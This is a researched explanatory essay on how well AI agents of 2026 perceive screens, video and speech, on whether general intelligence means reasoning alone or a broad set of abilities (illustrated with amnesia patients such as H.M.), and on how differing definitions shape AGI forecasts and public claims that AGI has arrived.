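An agent usually perceives a computer through screenshots, which the harness captures shortly after each action. The main alternative is the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers also use to read a screen aloud to blind people. It lists buttons, menus and text boxes, including some that aren't visible at the time, with their names, roles and current values.

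Whether the tree helps depends on the program. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) gave an agent one task in each of nine applications. Adding the tree to the screenshots cut an image-editing task from 49 steps to 17. On a spreadsheet task, the agent needed 14 steps with screenshots alone but used all 50 permitted steps when it also had the tree. The tree for a spreadsheet program can contain thousands of entries. Building the tree took 3 to 26 seconds.

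An agent can often avoid the interface, for example by reading the text of a web page without looking at the layout. But some things, such as a photo of a damaged boiler, have no text version, and some websites are badly built. If a developer makes a button out of a picture and gives it no label, the accessibility tree may show only an unnamed button, and the agent then has to look at the picture. Blind people's screen readers have the same problem with unlabeled buttons.

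### Noticing what has changed

The best agents' scores on OSWorld's short tasks suggest that they are good at finding things on a still screen. They are worse at working out what has changed between screens. Pillai and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Desktop-Delta Bench, which they built from recordings of people doing office work. In 463 of its items, the model gets three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot is a decoy from another recording, which the model has to identify before ordering the other two. The model isn't told whether there is a decoy, so there are 12 possible answers and a random guess is right 8.3% of the time.

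The highest scores were 65.1% without a decoy and 65.7% with one. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the decoy in up to 97.1% of cases but got only 51.4% of the full answers right. When it had found the decoy, it put the other two screenshots in the right order only about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Another 1,550 items show the screen just before and after an action, and the model has to say what the person did. Opus 4.8 reproduced the typed text exactly in 84% of the typing items, but no model got more than 46% of the keyboard shortcuts exactly right. A shortcut can have a tiny visible effect, such as when saving a file changes a single character in the title bar.

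These scores probably understate how well agents do in practice, because a working agent has a record of the order of its screenshots and what it did between them. The weakness matters more when something else changes the screen, or when an action silently fails and the agent continues as if it had worked. Human reviewers discarded any set of screenshots without one clearly correct order, so an attentive person should do well, though this is an inference and not a measured score. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra.

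### Fast workers with slow reactions

Agents used to be very slow, but they have become much faster. Abhyankar and colleagues describe one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a typical user could do in under 30 seconds. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed many agents on identical virtual machines, from when each received its instructions until it stopped. On 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8% and averaged 90 seconds. On 52 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75.0% at high effort, counting partial credit, and took about 15 minutes.

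A typical task takes a person about two minutes on the first test and a skilled person about 1.6 hours on the second, so Astra is no slower than people at this kind of work. In OpenAI's own simulation of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes.

Astra is fast partly because it performs several actions each time it looks at the screen. It finished the OSWorld tasks in an average of 5.9 batches of actions each, at about one batch every 15 seconds. This works well for filling in a form, but not when something on the screen needs a response within two seconds.

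Sending the agent screenshots sooner doesn't solve the problem. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds, Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one case, Astra chose "Save As" and received a screenshot from before the dialog box had appeared. It didn't request another until 5.8 seconds later, although a wait of about a tenth of a second would have been enough.

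Some of these failures are easy to fix in the harness. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked agents to click on a balloon drifting across the screen. One agent chose the right spot, but the balloon moved while the model was computing, and the click missed by 84 pixels. They then had the software re-aim each click at the balloon's latest position just before sending it. At the higher speeds, success rose from 0% to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. A similar fix might help with the moving pop-up that agents failed to handle on OSWorld 2.0.

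Less predictable changes are harder to handle. Su, Shao and colleagues (*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, 2026) added a small second model that monitors the screen continuously and interrupts the main model if, say, an error message appears. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, this raised their larger agent's success rate only from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of about two tasks.

Fast games are harder still. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small games that keep running while the model thinks. In one, the player has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys drift in three dimensions. They also slowed the games or paused them between moves, which gave the model more time without changing the task. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra at its "extra high" reasoning setting.

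| Condition | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |
| Normal speed, with permission to write code | 31% |

Most of Astra's failures at normal speed therefore came from slowness, not poor reasoning or vision. Slowness can also cause failures when a model doesn't need to see. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives models a text description of each game, and Mario can still run into an enemy while the model is deciding whether to jump.

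Writing code helped because a program can react much faster than the model that wrote it. For the drifting keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key by its appearance and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Passing a game this way counts under the strong standard, so Astra's relevant score is 31%. One of the human authors, who hadn't seen the games before, passed 9 out of 20. With so few games, that person's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, and one researcher doesn't represent the average player. Astra may not be far behind the average person at these games, but nobody has tested enough people to tell.

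### Following video and speech

Standard agents miss whatever happens between screenshots, and they hear nothing. Suppose a speaker in an online meeting says the launch date has moved to 28 April, while the slide shows only a list of team members. An agent with only screenshots can't learn the new date, however well it reasons.

Turning sound and movement into text solves much of this. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a harness that captures extra images between actions, transcribes speech, and has the model write a short description of anything new it sees. In a test of 100 browser tasks, such as following a meeting or counting how many reviews in a rotating display contain a certain word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 with ordinary screenshots and 82 with the harness. About 19 of the 44 extra tasks came from a better-organised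 description of each page, and the rest came from the added sights and sounds. Games were the exception, because the extra processing made the agents react even more slowly.

A model that works from transcripts can do better than one that processes speech directly. On 12 tasks that required listening, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 12 using transcripts, while OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 completed only two using screenshots and live audio. When Li and Shi also gave gpt-realtime-2 a list of the buttons and text boxes on the page, it completed 11, so it had been able to hear what it needed but not to act on it.

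A system can take its time transcribing a recorded talk, but on a live call the other person expects an answer within a second or so, and may hesitate, interrupt or talk to someone else in the room. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of how systems handle live conversation. It checks, for example, whether a system stays quiet when the speaker has only paused, and how it reacts when the speaker interrupts. Speed alone is no longer the main obstacle. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a voice system that responds in 0.625 seconds on average. Some designs use a quick model to keep the conversation going while a slower one reasons or looks things up.

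Completing a task during a call is harder. In *τ-Voice* (2026), simulated customers phone an AI agent that works for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. A call counts as solved only if the agent takes the required actions and leaves the company's database in the right state, according to *Jarvis* (2026), which uses the same 278 tasks. In March 2026, voice systems completed 42% to 68% of the tasks with studio-quality sound, but only 29% to 43% with background noise and varied accents. GPT-5 completed more than 80% of them by text. Part of this gap probably comes from less time to reason rather than mishearing, since GPT-5 could think before it answered. Newer voice models may do better.

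Even this test has only one caller, simulated by a computer. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 works that evaluate voice agents. Only 13 checked what the agent had actually done, including only two of the 26 that covered conversations with several people. There is therefore very little evidence about whether an AI system could handle a family video call in which several people talk at once and one of them holds a broken tap up to the camera.

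### Poor eyesight or poor reasoning?

The newest visual tests contain many questions that people find easy and models get wrong. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of them in at least one of three attempts, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Models still make simple visual mistakes, but these figures overstate the problem because the researchers removed questions that models already answered reliably. The figures also don't measure how often models would make such mistakes in everyday use.

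*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison with people. Its 522 questions are about what an image or short video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone has stopped running for a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. On videos alone, the scores were 91.9% and 51.1%. The human score may be a little high for the average person, since the researchers kept only questions that all the reviewers agreed on, but that can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

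This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that the best models reason as well as an average person. The questions need no expert knowledge, and the researchers rejected any that became obvious when they enlarged part of the picture. But most errors seem to have occurred before any reasoning began. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers from all the models they tested and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible and only 5% to faulty deduction. In another 41%, the model failed to infer something that wasn't shown, such as a person's motive, which could be due to either vision or reasoning.

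Describing the scenes in words would help settle this. *Lost in Perception* (2026) uses this method for physics and geometry problems, replacing each image with a perfect caption to see whether the model can find the answer. If a model were given the caption "A man stops running as the bus pulls away" and still couldn't explain why he stopped, it would have a problem with reasoning. But whoever writes the caption may already do part of the reasoning, as with the written versions of Raven's puzzles.

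ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids the problem by giving models text where people see a picture, but the two formats aren't equivalent. A person can see at a glance that a cluster of cells forms a door, while a model has to work this out from 4,096 separate values. But the model also gets the exact position of every cell, which a person can only estimate, so it is unclear which side benefits more. A perfect score shows that a model can work out a game's rules from text, but not that it could have played the same game by looking at a screen.

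### Which gaps matter

A system that misreads photographs, hears nothing and takes ten minutes over each move can still qualify as weak AGI, as long as it can take in problems in some form and has enough time to answer. But poor vision doesn't excuse bad reasoning about a scene that someone has accurately described to the system.

For strong AGI, a gap matters only if it stops the system from doing things that average people do. A system doesn't need hearing if a transcript arrives in time, and a 15-second delay doesn't matter on a form with no time limit. Failure at very fast games shouldn't count for much either, since many people are bad at them. But a system would not be a strong AGI if it couldn't hold an ordinary video call, follow a short clip or understand a photo from a relative. Nearly everyone can do these things, and a system often can't use text or code instead. By late 2026,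 the best agents saw and worked quickly enough for most routine office software, but judging by the evidence on everyday images and live conversation, they were still well short of the strong standard.

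## Is general intelligence the ability to reason or the whole set of abilities?

The best models of late 2026 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game better than most people, but they misread everyday photographs, and nobody has shown that they can keep track of promises made over a month. Some people would say that such a system has general intelligence and only lacks some useful extra abilities, while others would say that those abilities are part of general intelligence.

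### The case for reasoning

The argument for a standard based on reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People are the model for general intelligence, and they can do many things that evolution never prepared them for.
2. They can do these things because they can work out what to do in new situations. Their existing skills are mostly a product of that ability.
3. A system that works things out as well as people do therefore has general intelligence, whatever else it lacks.

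The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued for the first two steps. In *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, he notes that dozens of experts took years to get an AI to drive a car or use a mouse, whereas a person can learn either with a few hours of practice, using a brain design that has hardly changed in 100,000 years. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a single design whose copies could learn every job in the economy without new research and development for each one.

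The neuroscientist Blake Richards doubted that a generally intelligent system could exist. The no free lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm can beat all others on every possible task. Richards granted that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks nobody cares about, but he still didn't expect one system to fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about your grandmother's visit. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes answers that an AGI wouldn't need these skills in advance. If someone asked it to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold, an existing program, or read the literature and invent one. Folding proteins is very different from directing traffic, but working out how to build a system for each is a similar problem. This is a good answer, and it explains how a single ability could be general without making a system good at everything from the start.

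Byrnes doesn't conclude that average reasoning is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ from 2024, gives the example of an AGI that can found a company as skilfully as the most competent remote-only chief executive on Earth. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes one that can build a company to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Lenthall-Cleary objected that nearly everyone can figure things out to some extent, but hardly anyone can do it at that level. Byrnes replied that the company was an example, not part of the definition. It was chosen to be obviously beyond current AI, for people who thought AI had nothing left to achieve once models passed the hardest exams. Even so, Byrnes's later examples are the achievements of whole societies, such as inventing science from scratch.

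A second difference, which matters more here, is that Byrnes's standard requires lasting memory. When a reader suggested that an AGI of this kind would have to improve itself, Byrnes compared it to someone who spends the first few months of a new job learning it. A system that works out how to drive in the morning and has forgotten by the evening hasn't learned to drive. Byrnes's standard therefore includes the online learning that a weak AGI may lack, and is closer to Chollet's definition of AGI as efficient learning than to reasoning alone. To defend weak AGI as a kind of general intelligence, one also has to show that good reasoning can exist without new lasting memories, as it can in people.

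### A patient with a normal IQ and almost no new memories

In September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, long known to researchers only as H.M. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure needed to remember events. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes an examination 19 months after the operation. Molaison gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room, but denied that anyone had spoken to him.

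His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and a long series of tests found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his score on a memory scale, where 100 is about average, was 67. As soon as he started a new test he forgot the previous one, and he didn't recognise it if the examiner repeated it. A second patient, a doctor called D.C., had an IQ of 122 and a memory score of 70. He drew a dog and an elephant for Milner, and half an hour later he didn't recognise the drawings as his own.

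Molaison's IQ stayed about the same as he aged. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, although the paper also argues that he had some trouble with language.

Molaison's IQ scores can't show that memory isn't part of intelligence, because an IQ test consists of short problems and doesn't require anyone to remember new information for days. If intelligence includes learning from experience, Molaison lost some of it and the test didn't measure the loss. The scores do show that a person can reason normally for as long as a problem lasts and remember almost nothing afterwards, and a weak AGI would be in much the same position.

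Molaison had also had 27 years to learn English, arithmetic and how to take a test, and the operation spared his early memories. Perhaps a mind can do without new memories only after it has formed. Children with developmental amnesia, whose hippocampus was damaged early in life, are a test of this. According to *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, most learned to walk, talk, read and count at the usual ages, but as they grew older they lost their belongings, failed to deliver messages and forgot their own birthday parties. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reviews the three best-known cases, who had about half the normal volume of hippocampus and severe difficulty remembering events, but normal intelligence and general knowledge.

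So a mind can form without a normal memory for events. But these children kept much of what they learned, including thousands of words, or they could never have learned to read. A boy known as CC, who lost his memory at ten after wider brain damage, did worse. *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition* reports that his vocabulary growth was far from normal five years later. None of these patients developed normal reasoning without any lasting learning, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A language model doesn't either, because it learns a huge amount in training, before its weights are fixed. In this respect it is more like Molaison than like a child who never learned anything.

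Normal IQ doesn't guarantee that every kind of thinking is intact. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reports that patients with this kind of amnesia tend to describe imagined and future events in fragments and with fewer details. According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, when asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, Molaison answered "whatever is beneficial". But Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, found that patients were about as good as other people at working out how events might have gone differently. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, note that another patient, P01, could imagine future scenes normally despite dense amnesia. Planning one's own future may well depend more on memory than solving a puzzle does.

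### The case for breadth

P01 was studying for a PhD when an illness damaged his hippocampus on both sides. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he had a verbal IQ of 116 afterwards, with normal language and perception, but had to give up the degree because of his memory. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that young people with the condition can't become as independent as others their age. How much a patient can do depends on how bad the memory loss is. One of Scoville's patients, who had a milder loss and an IQ of 96, earned her living as a domestic worker.

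The argument for breadth starts from cases like P01's. We expect a generally intelligent person to be able to hold a job, follow a conversation and remember what the boss said last week. We can usually infer these abilities from good reasoning, because in people they tend to go together and amnesia is rare. But a machine can have some of them without the others, so it could pass every reasoning test and still be unable to hold a job. Calling it generally intelligent because of those tests would lead people to expect abilities it doesn't have.

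Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think AGI has arrived, but in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) they note that passing an exam is much weaker evidence of wider ability in a model than in a person. When a person passes a law exam, we assume they can also handle related questions and tasks that weren't on it, but a model's developers may have trained it narrowly on that type of exam. Machines can also combine abilities that are separate in people. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in a language model.

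The argument shows that reasoning scores are poor evidence of a machine's other abilities, but not that those abilities are part of intelligence. P01's verbal IQ was a poor guide to whether he could finish a PhD, but few people would say that his illness had left him without general intelligence. Someone who defines general intelligence as the whole set of abilities could answer that P01 is a human being with an injury, while the machine never had the missing ability. But then two systems that can do the same things would be judged differently because of their histories, and both weak and strong AGI are supposed to depend only on what a system can do.

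A better argument for breadth is that a lasting gap can be evidence of poor reasoning. Byrnes's AGI would build whatever it lacked. A system that reasons well, knows that it forgets, and has a notebook and plenty of time should find a way to work around its forgetfulness. GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it was too slow to hit a drifting keyboard and wrote a script to do it. A system that doesn't work around its other gaps may not reason well outside puzzles. Molaison's case limits the argument, because he hardly seemed to realise that he had had an operation and so could not plan around its effects. This limit applies less to a model, because its harness can supply a reminder at the start of every session.

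### "The evidence is clear"

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that AI already has general intelligence. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They add that no exact threshold exists, and that we should judge machines as we judge each other, by their behaviour. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises their three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, and the next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which the paper doesn't require because few humans achieve it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judged that the leading models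 had met the first two.

They also answered a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes alongside replies from philosophers.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models don't form goals of their own | An oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent |
| They have no body | Nor does an imaginary alien who talks to us only by radio |
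| They have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different |
| They confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and illusions too |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year to reach the same level |

Daniel Story pointed out that if general intelligence means doing nearly everything a human mind can do, it is odd to dismiss the demand for a human ability, such as controlling a body, as unfair and human-centred. The definition measures breadth, but several of the answers rely on a narrower idea of intelligence, which a mind could have while lacking many abilities. The alien on the radio, for example, may be very intelligent in this narrower sense and still fail the definition.

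Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly, which an oracle doesn't do. Since then, the best models have worked out the unstated goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games and changed plans that turned out to be wrong, which is some evidence that they can do this. But they do so only after someone has started the game, so Conner's objection still applies to systems that have to decide for themselves what needs doing.

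The chess example is right about skills that a system already has, but not about skills it still needs to learn. If a chess master needed ten years to learn each new opening, rivals would soon overtake them. The objection about data is therefore a serious one for strong AGI when applied to learning at work, but not when applied to the original training.

Tim Maudlin rejected judging intelligence from behaviour, arguing that a large enough table listing an answer to every possible input could behave perfectly without being intelligent. He compared the problem to recognising fruit, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Like Searle's Chinese room, this objection doesn't affect either of Lenthall-Cleary's standards, since both concern only performance. But the fruit comparison also supports the more modest conclusion that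 we should test more of what a machine can do than we would for a person.

The *Nature* article was also early by the reasoning standard, since no model passed the average tester on ARC-AGI-3 until seven months later.

### General but not yet good

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached the same conclusion in 2023. They separated generality from level of ability, so a system can be fully general and still often be wrong. To illustrate how open-ended a language model's tasks can be, they invented the task of finding pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its tiny memory and frequent faults.

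The distinction is useful, and *General intelligence*, an explanatory article on LessWrong, draws a similar one. It suggests that a mind could be weaker than a human's but still highly general. The ENIAC comparison is less convincing. A slow computer with enough memory can eventually run any program that a fast one can, so its generality is separate from its speed. But GPT-4 could not have solved the problems that GPT-6 solves, even with a year to work on them. It was general in that it would attempt almost any request, which is much weaker than being able to work everything out. It would fail a large share of those requests, including the sample tasks for on-the-spot reasoning, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no marks.

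Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also divide criticisms of AI into empirical ones, which predict that a method won't work, and prescriptive ones, which require an AGI to be built in a certain way. They reject prescriptive criticisms because a system that passes a good test has passed it however it was built. Gary Marcus, one of the critics they had in mind, replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that AGI was still only a prediction.

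### What Bach and Goertzel find missing

Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser in September 2026 that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, and would learn and reason much better after training on far less text than the whole internet. The requirement about training text is prescriptive in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, since how much text a model was trained on before its release makes no difference to what it can do now. But slow learning after release does make a difference, and testers can measure it.

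Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. Comparing it with himself sets a high standard, because Goertzel is an experienced AI researcher and most people could not do what he does. His claim about creativity is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. A system could hardly have found that proof without any creativity, though creativity in mathematics may not carry over to other fields.

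### Facts and words

Byrnes once suggested that readers who dislike the term "AGI" use a browser extension to replace it with another. Replacing it in the claims above shows which disagreements are about more than the word. Byrnes can agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that language models attempt an enormous range of tasks, and both sides can accept that the models of 2023 made simple mistakes. They mostly disagree about whether to call such a system AGI. Whether someone with P01's abilities counts as generally intelligent is also mainly a question about the term, since nobody disputes what he could and couldn't do.

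The AI researcher Julian Togelius wants to drop the term "AGI". In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), he argues that it can't be defined and asks what a system that can do "everything" would have to do. Byrnes thinks we need some word, "AGI" or another, for systems that could do what humanity has done. Byrnes has the better case, but people still need to answer Togelius's question whichever word they choose.

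Other disagreements remain even when nobody uses the word. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that models would probably soon be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million online, handling everything from choosing a product to dealing with the manufacturer. Byrnes predicted in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would never build a large company unaided, whatever software people put around them, because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. One reader of the 2024 FAQ instead expected longer context windows, more senses and better reasoning to gradually turn language models into what Byrnes describes.

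Nobody has settled this question. In a 2025 post, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved even if companies spent billions on it, because the right idea is hard to find. Alpöge and Claude proved it 17 months later. The proof should make us less confident about what language models will never do, but a mathematician worked with the model, and proving a theorem is a different task from keeping a company running for years.

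The most important open question in choosing between reasoning and breadth is whether a system that reasons well can acquire its missing abilities by itself. If it can, a weak AGI with enough time and tools would turn itself into a strong one. If it can't, engineers will have to add memory, hearing and on-the-job learning separately, and Byrnes would take that need as a sign that the system was never an AGI.

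## How does the choice of definition change forecasts and claims of arrival?

Two forecasters can agree about everything AI will be able to do and still give dates for AGI that are years apart if they define AGI differently. Suppose a forecaster gives AI systems a 95% chance of reaching human level in reasoning by a given date, 70% in memory, 80% in perception and 50% in online learning. Weak AGI requires only reasoning, so its chance is 95%. If strong AGI requires all four abilities and they are statistically independent, its chance is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 27%.

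The abilities probably aren't independent, but no link between them can raise the figure above 50%, because strong AGI requires online learning, which has a 50% chance of failure. The figure could even fall to zero if the failures overlapped as little as possible. Their chances are 5%, 30%, 20% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%, so every possible future could contain at least one failure.

More likely, the abilities tend to arrive together, since the same companies are working on all of them with the same chips. Suppose research goes well in half of futures, where the four chances are 100%, 90%, 95% and 80%. In the other half it goes badly, and the chances are 90%, 50%, 65% and 20%. These average to the forecaster's original figures. Strong AGI then has a 68% chance in the good half and 6% in the bad half, or 37% overall. That is ten points higher than if the abilities were independent,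 but still far below 95%.

Headlines usually give a date instead of a probability. Suppose the forecaster's date is three years away, and each ability has its own constant chance of arriving in any given month. Reasoning then has an even chance of arriving within about eight months, but the chance that all four abilities have arrived doesn't reach 50% until about four years and seven months. Two newspapers could quote the same forecaster accurately, with one reporting that AGI is less than a year away and the other that it is almost five years away.

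The example slightly overstates what strong AGI requires, because strong AGI is defined by tasks rather than abilities. A system that worked around one of the gaps, for instance by keeping good notes, might not need all four abilities.

### Metaculus's two questions

The most quoted public forecasts of AGI come from two questions on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter and update a forecast. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the easier tests. Its companion omits the word "weakly" and sets harder ones. Both require a single unified software system (Metaculus, 2023), so a chess program attached to a chatbot wouldn't count.

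| Question | What the system must do | What this mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass for a person in a typed conversation (a Turing test) | Reasoning, and imitating people |
| Weakly general AI | Get at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas | Reasoning |
| Weakly general AI | Beat three-quarters of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Reasoning and perception |
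| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Learning and perception |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it | Reasoning, perception, and imitating people |
| General AI | Answer exam questions in dozens of subjects | Knowledge and reasoning |
| General AI | Solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews | Reasoning |
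| General AI | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Perception and control of a robot |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that can be understood only with common sense. In "The jar wouldn't go in the bag because it was too wide", "it" means the jar. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game with keys, ladders and traps. Game-playing programs failed at it for years because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

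"Weakly general AI" requires more than weak AGI, despite the similar name. A blind system that reasoned better than any mathematician would be a weak AGI, but it wouldn't qualify as "weakly general AI" because it couldn't read the exam pages or see the game. The game also runs in real time, and even GPT-6 Astra was too slow for most fast games. But the question requires much less than strong AGI, since nothing in it resembles a month of office work and a system wouldn't need to remember the game after exploring the last room.

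The companion question doesn't match strong AGI either. It is too strict because it requires building a model car, which people don't do on a computer. A system that could do every computer task perfectly would fail if it couldn't control a robot. The question is also too lenient, because the system never has to keep track of anything longer than the two-hour conversation, in which judges can send text, images and audio files, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A system that forgot everything overnight could meet all four criteria. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related objection, that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities for itself might still count. In that small play-money market, the chance that the question would prove too weak stood at 76%.

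The two questions also use different human standards. The tests for weakly general AI should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while each test for general AI only has to be possible for some humans.

Both questions may also resolve long after a capable system exists. In a Turing test, a model would reveal itself by instantly multiplying ten-digit numbers or by truthfully saying it is an AI, so the developer would have to train it to hide what it is. Someone also has to run all of the tests on one system and publish the results, and a laboratory has little reason in 2026 to test its system on an Atari game and an old school exam.

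### How the forecasts have moved

A Metaculus median is the date by which the forecasters, taken together, think there is an even chance of success. Metaculus showed medians for both questions in February and October 2025. The July figure also comes from Metaculus, and the March 2026 figure comes from a copy saved by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
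| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

The median date for weakly general AI moved forward by more than five months and then back, ending within four days of where it started. The median for general AI moved later by nearly a year and then most of the way back. The gap between the two medians was much larger than any of these movements, at almost five years in February 2025 and more than five and a half in October. Someone who wants to know whether forecasters have become more optimistic must therefore compare answers to the same question.

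Both questions were open in October 2025, and the one about general AI was still open in March 2026. These medians all predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to 100%, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think at the end of 2026. The forecasts were also very uncertain. In October 2025, the middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

A third question asks how many months will pass between "a (weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the median answer was 32.8 months. Counted from 17 October 2027, that puts superintelligence in July 2030, about three years before the median date for general AI. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since a superintelligence could presumably handle the exam questions and model car in the general AI question.

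This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI, and one can't always add medians like this. Some of the possible delays were very long, so the true median for superintelligence would probably be later than July 2030. But forecasters may also expect superintelligence to come first, because it might exist as software for some time before anyone built a robot with good enough hands.

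Individual forecasters also change their minds, and their new dates are hard to interpret without a definition. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within months. By his own account, AGI should now look closer, but reports that he has brought forward his forecast are unconfirmed. Any new date from him would be a forecast of systems that learn as efficiently as people, which is neither weak nor strong AGI.

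### What Brockman and Huang said

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim to have developed AGI by the end of the year. Less than a year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he thought AGI had arrived, and Nvidia's chief executive agreed. It is less clear whether OpenAI itself made the claim, since Business Standard notes that its launch materials did not. The table gives the standard behind each of the best-known claims of 2026, as far as the speaker revealed it.

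| Speaker | What would count as AGI | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, March | Building a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Neither |
| Greg Brockman, April | Doing almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer | Strong AGI |
| Greg Brockman, September | No definition, but he stressed computer use and learning from the user | Unclear, perhaps strong AGI |
| Jensen Huang, September | No definition | Impossible to say |
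| Gary Marcus, September | Eight of ten set tasks, some at the level of a Nobel or an Oscar | Between strong AGI and weak ASI |

Brockman was clearest in April, when Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Huang that AGI already existed. Brockman answered that he was "basically like 70-80% there". He said the models were superhuman at writing code but still struggled with some very basic tasks. He expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be jagged, but with a "floor" high enough that AI could do almost any intellectual task involving a computer.

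This is close to strong AGI because it concerns computer tasks and depends on what a system does worst, so being excellent at mathematics can't make up for being unable to file an expense claim. "Almost" sensibly allows for a few failures. The main difference is that Brockman didn't say how well the AI had to do each task, or compared with whom.

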